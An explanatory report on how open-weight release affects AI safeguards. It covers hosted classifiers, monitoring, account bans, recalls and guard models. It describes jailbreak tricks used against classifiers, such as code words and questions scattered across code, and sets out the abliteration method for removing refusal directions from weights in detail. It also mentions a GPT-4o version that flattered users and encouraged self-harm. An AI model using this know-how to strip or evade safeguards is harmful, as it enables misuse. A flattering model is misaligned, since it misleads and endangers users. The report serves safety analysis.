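# Which AI safeguards still work once a model's weights are public

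## Open weights, hosted models and the places a safeguard can sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. A hosted model stays on its operator's servers, and users can only send it requests, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Anthropic's Claude models are hosted. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is open-weight. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company put the weights on Hugging Face, the site where developers usually publish models.

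Developers of hosted models guard against misuse with training, filters and enforced rules of use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that none of these methods gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. Some stop working altogether and others keep working only for some users, depending largely on where the safeguard sits.

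### How a model is made and run

A language model predicts the text that follows its input, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that determine each prediction. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion. TrustList's *Ergo* lists the download at 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes, depending on how many bits store each weight. Running a model of that size requires data-centre hardware, which users can rent.

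In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens of text, and the training program gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, usually happens during fine-tuning. The same file of weights can therefore contain both dangerous knowledge and the model's tendency not to share it.

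The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested both hosted models and downloaded weights for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It sent questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs, but it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran them on its own cloud servers. A company that answers requests on its own machines can record them, filter them, or switch to another version of the model. Z.ai could do none of this with CAISI's copy. CAISI cautioned that tests through Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially on safeguards.

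The same model can be available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model went live on Moonshot's API on 23 October and that the weights were promised by 4 November. Amazon likewise sells access to Ergo on its own cloud while letting anyone download it. Such a hosted service may apply filters that the downloaded file lacks.

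"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Open-source software comes with code that anyone may read, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has written a counterpart for AI that also covers training data. Most "open" models do not meet the AI definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable releases and found none with the data recipe that the definition asks for. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the data and training code, but that the weights alone are enough to repurpose it. Access to the weights therefore matters most for safeguards. The missing data matters less, but without it outsiders can hardly check what a developer reports having filtered out.

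### Five points at which a safeguard can act

Casper and colleagues sort safeguards by stage in a model's life, from data curation to monitoring after release. Sorting them instead by what they act on makes it easier to see who controls each one once the weights are public.

| Where the safeguard acts | Example | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out texts on a dangerous subject | The gap in knowledge goes with every copy, but others can train the knowledge in |
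| Trained model | Refusal training | The refusals go with every copy, but others can train them away |
| System around the model | A filter on requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use one |
| User's account | Identity checks, bans | A private copy needs no account with the developer |
| Action after release | Repairing or withdrawing a bad version | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies still work |

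The first two rows list model-level safeguards, which are stored in the weights as trained refusals or missing knowledge. Moonshot tried to leave knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The remaining rows list system-level safeguards, which lie outside the weights.

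CAISI's test shows that system-level safeguards can be switched off while model-level safeguards stay active. To measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI tested versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, while the public versions kept them. The model-level safeguards stayed active in every model, including GLM-5.2. Because CAISI did not try to remove them, it called its results on GLM-5.2's refusals a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

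Casper and colleagues say open-weight models pose special difficulties because users can alter them at will and run them without oversight, and the developer can never recall them.

Altering the model does the most damage to model-level safeguards. Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, work on hosted models too, but a person with the weights can also change the model itself. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. On that view, a developer can at best make tampering (deliberately weakening a model's safeguards by changing its weights or internal activations) difficult, so the useful measure is how much data, computing power and skill it takes. A filter doesn't provide even that protection, because the person running the model can leave it out.

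When people run a model privately, the developer loses the chance to notice and respond to abuse. Casper and colleagues also compare OpenAI's ability to recall two of its models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Taking the file off Hugging Face would have made new copies harder to get, but existing copies would have kept running.

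### What people gain from open weights

The same three facts account for much of what users value. An organisation that runs its own copy sends no data back to the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) adds that the developer cannot change or retire a model that others have come to depend on, though this permanence is a hazard if the model is dangerous. Amazon (2026) says its customers want weights so that they can control the hardware and adapt a model with their own data.

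Open weights let researchers read a model's internal activations, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments on an identical copy, which an API seldom allows. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a near-frontier system, and some of AISI's research depends on having weights. Hugging Face also used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

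Cost is easier to measure. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so someone renting hardware could pay more or less. Releasing a model's weights can also ease shortages of computing capacity. Moonshot ran out of capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) observed that published weights would let other organisations host the model.

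The political benefit of open weights is the hardest to quantify. If anyone can run a strong model, a handful of companies have less power over who uses AI and on what terms. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes an open letter supporting open models that 25 companies and institutions signed in July 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, backed it, arguing that openness prevents the concentration of power. Some signatories also stand to profit, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that the models run on. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, and inferred a likely benefit from research on open-source software and open science. Whether such gains outweigh the weaker safeguards is a separate dispute.

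### Who publishes strong models, and how far they trail

The Chinese companies Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek publish many of the strongest open weights. Xinhua, citing Hugging Face, put the Chinese share of the site's downloads over the previous year at 41%, more than any other country's. Amazon's comparison table for Ergo also includes the French model Mistral Large 4 and two American models, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

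*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December, gives the newest general estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best hosted models. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which allows comparison of models over time, and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model with 337 points, was 93 days behind, measured from Claude Fable 5.1. Ergo, with 323 points, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The lag grows daily until someone publishes better weights, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out.

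Other methods give similar estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the lag over each day from January to late May 2026 and got four months. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier hosted one unless the hosted model was better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring a strictly higher score would have given six months. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

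These estimates are probably too low. Developers of hosted models do not always release their best ones, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train for. A LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 on the private ones. Amazon's results show a similar split. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the public coding test DeepSWE and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2, but on very long tasks that Amazon had kept out of training, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable 72.6. Amazon was promoting a competitor to both models, so its private test deserves some caution. Kimi still beat GPT-5.5, a hosted model from April 2026, which scored 7.3 on that test, so a large gap in scores can mean a modest lag in months when the leading models are improving this fast.

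For misuse, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the gap in general ability. AISI's July tests put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks and just under seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, compared with six to ten months for the models it had tested through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported that gap for the newer GLM-5.3. The latest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), found that Kimi performed about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap "has broadly held". Kimi reached that level even though Moonshot says it cut hacking data from training, but the effect of the cut can't be measured without comparing Kimi with a version trained on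 the uncut data.

AISI treats the interval as time for defenders to prepare. If the interval stays the same length, abilities that developers now restrict with filters and account checks will be downloadable in well under a year.

### Careful, careless and hostile users

Whether a safeguard works on an open-weight model depends on who is running the model. A careful deployer, such as a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, has no reason to strip out refusals and may well add protections such as a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or not allowed. Casper and colleagues call filters of this sort very valuable to release alongside the weights and, in the same passage, trivial to disable. Both descriptions are true, because a filter helps a deployer who wants to keep it but can't stop another user from removing it.

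A careless modifier also means no harm but changes the model, as when a company fine-tunes it on its own customer letters. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often did not detect the loss. A safeguard helps this user only if it survives ordinary changes or if its failure is easy to notice.

A deliberate misuser wants the harmful answer and will try to remove whatever prevents it. This person can bypass every system-level safeguard, which leaves only the model-level ones and the effort needed to undo them. Misusers vary widely in skill and budget, so a safeguard that stops an amateur with a rented graphics card may delay a well-funded group by only an afternoon.

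These users depend on one another. Casper and colleagues describe a supply chain in which open-weight models are modified and redistributed many times, often across borders. The hospital may have downloaded a version that someone else fine-tuned, and the fine-tuning may have made the model less safe without either of them knowing.

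## Safeguards that need the developer to run the model

Several safeguards on hosted models depend on the developer controlling the servers, and they fail for slightly different reasons once the weights are public. Anthropic's are a useful example because the company has explained them at length, partly in response to a US government order that took two of its models out of service in June 2026.

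### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier here is a smaller AI model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers, and stops exchanges that break the rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a method for building classifiers that withstand jailbreaks. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may and may not do. It then generates artificial conversations from the rules and trains the classifier on them. Under one rule, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly.

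According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of harmless requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a contest to break it found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

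That version used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and later testers got past both. Some scattered a forbidden question across a long piece of computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model write in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. A filter that checks only the answer cannot determine what "food flavorings" stands for. These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from its normal 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

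In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system with two stages. While the main model writes, a probe reads its internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. The probe is little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, converted into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The score is averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the second stage. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the answer together with the request, which makes code words easier to catch. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system refuses if the total is too high.

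The probe saves computation by reusing numbers that the main model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. When they ran the system in the background on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system increased computation by roughly 1%.

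The evidence on robustness is good but thinner than the evidence on cost. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one attack that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none that got answers to all eight. Testers had found 13 such attacks on the first-generation design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, but would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. Expert testers working outside the contest had also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version without the probe, though they needed much effort and automated tools.

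Cunningham and colleagues give no overall block rate to compare with the earlier 95%. The closest figure is an attack success rate of about 1.4% for the probe alone, measured on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers. The probe and classifier together did better. Recorded attacks cannot adapt to a new defence, so this figure probably understates how often real attacks would succeed.

A classifier doesn't need to know who the user is, but it has to run between the user and the model. A probe also needs the model's activations, which exist only on the machine that runs the model. After a release, the user controls that machine and whatever runs between them and the model.

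### One model served as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it described as "the same underlying model". Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier fired, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity classifiers turned off.

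Anthropic had reason to separate the two groups. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's tests Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known vulnerability in the Windows kernel. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks when the classifiers were set to block, although nobody in that test was trying to evade them. A contest of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

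Classifiers alone could not have served both groups, because many requests look the same whoever sends them. In a later account of its hacking safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk (such as writing exploits or penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission), low-risk (such as scanning systems that are already public), and benign (such as debugging). A hired tester and a criminal may phrase a high-risk request identically. The difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", in Anthropic's words. Neither a classifier nor a model with refusals trained into its weights can determine that from the text, so the operator has to find it out some other way and then treat the two customers differently.

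A developer that runs a model on its own servers can lift restrictions for vetted users. A security firm can apply to Anthropic, and once Anthropic has vetted it, the server sends the firm's requests to the model without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic can also lift restrictions by subject. It planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep the hacking safeguards. According to Axios, OpenAI also reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

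Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two upgrades. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one model under two levels of safeguards, with verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Benchmark scores roughly indicate how much the safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both run the same model, so the gap presumably comes from tasks that the classifiers redirected from Fable to a weaker model.

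Fable and Mythos are the same model, and most of the differences between the two products are on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, it would also be publishing Mythos. Anyone who downloaded them would have Mythos with its trained refusals, which people can remove from open-weight models at modest cost.

### Monitoring, identity and bans

A classifier judges one exchange at a time, so an attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless. Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, which requires the operator to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of all traffic, including traffic through other companies' clouds, to catch new jailbreaks and attacks that run across many requests. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time a person looked at it.

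Monitoring and classifiers also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that probably no company can make a model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed to make broad jailbreaks very difficult to find, and to detect and shut down any that succeeded. The one serious attack on the two-stage classifier system took a tester 30 hours. On a hosted service, the operator may notice suspicious requests during that time and step in before the attacker succeeds. Someone attacking a filter on their own computer can keep trying indefinitely without being monitored. A filter is therefore weaker in a private copy than on a hosted service, even if the user leaves it switched on.

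Some business customers disliked the 30-day rule, and Anthropic changed it. Under a system that Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. A developer that runs the model can therefore insist on monitoring without holding the data, because it can stop serving a customer who refuses. It has no such leverage over someone running a private copy, who doesn't depend on its service.

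Developers that host their models often know less about their users than vetted access might suggest. The order of 12 June required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. From an account, a developer can usually tell that the same customer has come back, and perhaps how they pay. To learn more, the developer must run a deliberate check, which is practical for a few hundred security firms but much harder for a mass-market product.

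Account bans also have this weakness, because a banned person can open another account unless something makes that difficult. Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and it has responded partly with rules based on an account's age. API accounts opened since the launch of Fable 5.1 cannot edit Claude's side of an earlier conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, which blocks a well-known way of extracting that reasoning. Older accounts kept this ability for the time being, to avoid breaking customers' software. Such a rule is possible only because each request comes from an account. Someone with a private copy of a model can edit anything in the conversation without an account.

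### Repairing and recalling a model

Users of a hosted model request it by name, and the operator decides which weights that name refers to. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it pointed the name back to the earlier weights, and users had to do nothing. Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The same repair to gpt-oss-120b would have required every owner of a copy to replace the file, and OpenAI has no list of those owners.

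Besides halting downloads, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests publishing a safer version, which may make the old one obsolete sooner. That depends on users wanting the safer version. Careful deployers do, but a misuser may prefer the old version because of its flaw, and will keep it.

The Fable 5 order showed how fast a developer can recall a model it hosts. The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after launch, and the company said the same day that it was removing both models. It described this as recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Bove (2026) reported that global access returned on 1 July after the government relaxed the controls, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed.

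The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The fix took about two weeks, with no mention of retraining the main model. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

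Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing dangerous. In its tests, many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but it also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If the behaviour had been dangerous, recalling Fable 5 would have removed only one source of it. A recall can protect the public only from abilities that aren't already available in models outside the operator's control.

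Being able to update safeguards after launch also lets a developer safely release a model with a filter that blocks too much, then narrow it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary medical ones. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After launch, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In August this cut biology-related interruptions by about 85%. In September a similar update cut hacking-related interruptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by around 60% per session, though part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable to search for vulnerabilities, not from better accuracy.

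An open-weight developer cannot start with a strict filter and loosen it later, because users remove a filter that annoys them. If the filter is too weak, it stays weak in every copy whose owner ignores the update.

### What each safeguard needs

These safeguards depend on hosting because a developer that hosts its model handles requests on its own machines, knows something about who sends them, and can change the copy that people use.

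| Safeguard | Requests pass through the developer's machines | Developer knows who is asking | Developer can change the copy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Usage monitoring | Needed, though a customer can hold the records | Must link requests from the same user | Not needed |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Needed, to turn away or restrict the unvetted | Needed | Not needed |
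| Account bans | Needed | Must recognise the account | Not needed |
| Patching and rollback | Needed to repair a classifier | Not needed | Needed to repair or replace the model |
| **After the weights are public** | **Fails for private copies** | **Fails for private copies** | **Fails for existing copies** |

Knowing a user's identity helps only if the developer can then refuse or restrict that user, which it does at the server that runs the model. A developer could check identities before each download of the weights, but it would not know who received copies from those users later.

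After the weights are released, these safeguards still apply to people who keep using the developer's own service. Moonshot can still filter and log API traffic for Kimi K3.1 Pro and ban users, but a user banned for misuse can download the same model.

### Guard models that ship beside the weights

A developer can't filter requests to copies of its model that others run, but it can publish a filter for them to use. Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI are guard models with downloadable weights. A deployer runs one next to the main model, much as Anthropic runs its classifiers, and passes requests and answers through it. Llama Guard labels text as safe or unsafe and identifies the kind of harm. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text breaks a given rule. gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy supplied by the deployer, who can revise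 the rules without retraining the model.

The UK AI Security Institute says such tools can protect against accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misusers, and give companies a safeguard to build into their own products. The last use is probably the most important. When a hospital puts a chatbot on its website, patients have no access to the weights, so they cannot remove the hospital's filter, just as Claude users cannot remove Anthropic's. The hospital itself can remove the filter, so a guard model offers no protection against misuse by the deployer.

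How well such a filter works depends heavily on how the deployer sets it up. Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it catch more harmful text but also flag more harmless text, so an accuracy figure means little without the false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, before comparing how many attacks each one missed. They tested none of the three published guard models. Their own classifiers covered one narrow subject and benefited from Anthropic's records of past attacks, so a hospital cannot assume that a general-purpose guard will do as well on self-harm or harassment.

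Some of the findings about classifier design should carry over. A guard that reads each answer together with the request is harder to fool than one that reads the answer alone. Per attempt, testers found serious attacks about half as often against a single classifier that read both as against the older pair of classifiers. Putting a cheap filter in front of an expensive one also saves money. In the version of the system that used two separate classifiers and no probe, the cheap first stage passed only about a tenth of traffic to the second. With other improvements, that version cost less than a fifth as much as the single classifier.

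Deployers who run open weights themselves can use probes, unlike customers of a hosted model, because they can read the activations that a probe needs. A bank that runs its own copy of GLM-5.2 could train a probe for it or use one that the developer published. The bank would have to check the probe again after any fine-tuning, because changing the weights may also change the activations.

Publishing a guard model also creates a risk for careful deployers, because an attacker can download the same guard, test thousands of phrasings against it in private, and send the deployer's chatbot only one that gets past the guard. Anthropic keeps its classifiers on its own servers, so anyone testing phrasings against them has to do it where the company can see. Deployers who use a published guard can reduce the risk by writing their own policy, fine-tuning the guard on their own traffic, or keeping secret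 which guard they use.

### Companies that host open models for others

Many people who use open-weight models never download them, but send requests to a company that has and pay by the token. One reply to the argument so far is that these hosts could restore the missing safeguards. A host has all three things in the table, since requests pass through its machines, its customers have accounts, and it can replace the model it serves. It could run a guard model on all traffic, keep records, check who its customers are, and withdraw a version that proved dangerous. The strongest models are so large that most of their use has to pass through a data centre, which strengthens the argument.

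Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their clouds, and Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied to third-party services like these as well as to its own. Outside hosts can evidently carry out a developer's safeguards, but these hosts did so because Anthropic decides who may serve Claude. Any company can download an open-weight model and serve it, and the developer can impose requirements only through the licence. Each host then decides for itself whether to use filters and keep records, and some of its customers may have chosen an open model to avoid both.

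Hosts also differ in how much they can see. A company that answers requests through its own API can read and filter every request. A company that rents out computers instead sees how many chips each customer uses and for how long. CAISI installed GLM-5.2 on such machines, and a misuser with enough money and skill could do the same with a model. To restore safeguards there, the cloud company would have to inspect what its customers compute, and businesses pay for private servers largely to avoid such inspection.

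Someone who wants to misuse the model can also switch hosts. If nine companies filter requests and a tenth does not, the tenth will attract the people the others turn away. It may operate in a country that allows unfiltered hosting, and it may serve a copy that has been modified not to refuse. A developer that keeps its weights private doesn't have this problem. For example, no other company can serve Claude without Anthropic's agreement.

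Safeguards at hosts could still stop many people. Someone who can pay for an API but cannot set up a cluster of rented chips depends on finding a permissive host, and a ban or filter at the large hosts makes one harder to find. A host can also fix a flaw in a model for thousands of customers at once, which helps careful customers who might never have heard of the flaw.

Hosts can count their own requests, but nobody counts the requests that people send to private copies, so the hosts' share of total use is unknown. Download counts are a poor substitute because one download may sit unused on a laptop while another serves a whole company. Casper and colleagues list such scattered use as a separate difficulty because it makes it hard for researchers to study the risks or find where intervening would do the most good.

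## How refusals are stored in a model and how they are removed

When someone runs a private copy of a model, its trained refusals are usually the main safeguard left. A person with the weights can remove most of them using a few hundred example requests and some arithmetic. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed how, and most later work on removing or protecting refusals builds on it.

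### The refusal direction

For each token it processes, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, known as the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to or subtracts from its numbers. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers.

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations just after the end of each request, before it began to answer. They then subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Repeating this at every layer and at several token positions gave many candidate directions. They used 64 more requests to choose the refusal direction, *r*, which is the candidate that best switched refusals off when removed and on when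 added, with the least change to other behaviour.

If *r* is scaled to length 1 and *h* is the model's list of numbers at some point, the following formula removes the direction:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

The dot product r·h measures how far *h* points along *r*. For example, if a model's list had only three numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (5, 2, 1), the dot product would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 times *r*, which is (2.76, 3.68, 0), from *h* leaves h′ = (2.24, −1.68, 1). The dot product of h′ and *r* is zero, so nothing remains along the refusal direction, and everything at right angles to it is unchanged.

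Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction *r* at every layer and token made the models refuse much less often and give unsafe answers. Adding *r* made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results indicate that *r* helps cause refusals.

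Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer puts before a conversation, the six altered Qwen and Llama 2 models tested answered between 61% and 80% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With their default system prompt, the altered Llama 2 models answered only 4% to 23%. The higher figures matter more for open weights, since anyone running a private copy can leave the system prompt out.

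### Making the change permanent

Subtracting *r* while the model runs requires special software. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights can make the same change. The residual stream is the sum of the token's starting values and whatever each layer adds. If none of those terms has a component along *r*, neither does the total.

The edit therefore replaces every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with W′ = W − rrᵀW. This applies the subtraction above to each column, so a column (5, 2, 1) becomes (2.24, −1.68, 1). The new matrix's output has no component along *r*, whatever its input. The result is an ordinary weights file that can be copied and run in standard software.

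None of this needs training, because a formula gives the new weights directly from the averages. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5. The edit is now generally called abliteration.

### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and abliteration

A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the attacker has to include it in each conversation, whereas an abliterated model answers plainly worded requests. But the two may act on the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues appended a jailbreak string to harmful requests in Qwen 1.8B and found that it strongly suppressed the refusal direction. The parts of the model that normally write to that direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The researchers studied only one string in one model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

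Fine-tuning and abliteration both change a model's weights, but abliteration requires no training and uses only example requests. Fine-tuning a model to remove refusals usually also requires examples of harmful answers. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, so it isn't limited, as abliteration is, to exposing what the model already knows.

That knowledge survives because it mostly comes from pretraining, and the edit removes only one dimension out of thousands. In Llama 3 70B, abliteration lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 79.9% to 79.8%, and the score on school-level maths problems from 91.2% to 90.8%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, whose MMLU score fell by one point while its attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 97%.

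A model can still represent a request as harmful internally even when it no longer refuses it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that located one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marked the request as harmful.

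A model altered to stop refusing may still give answers that aren't useful. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The danger of an altered model therefore depends on how capable the original was.

### One direction or several

Later work challenges the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. Removing a direction had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such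 directions with up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions that use no negative amounts. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did.

Directions at right angles to each other could still be parts of one mechanism, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay equally active when another is removed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the original difference-of-averages direction. Because the researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers, they may have missed some mechanisms or overstated how distinct the ones they found are.

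In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 reasons for refusing, including hate speech, requests too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, although the style of the refusals varied from moral judgement to "I don't understand".

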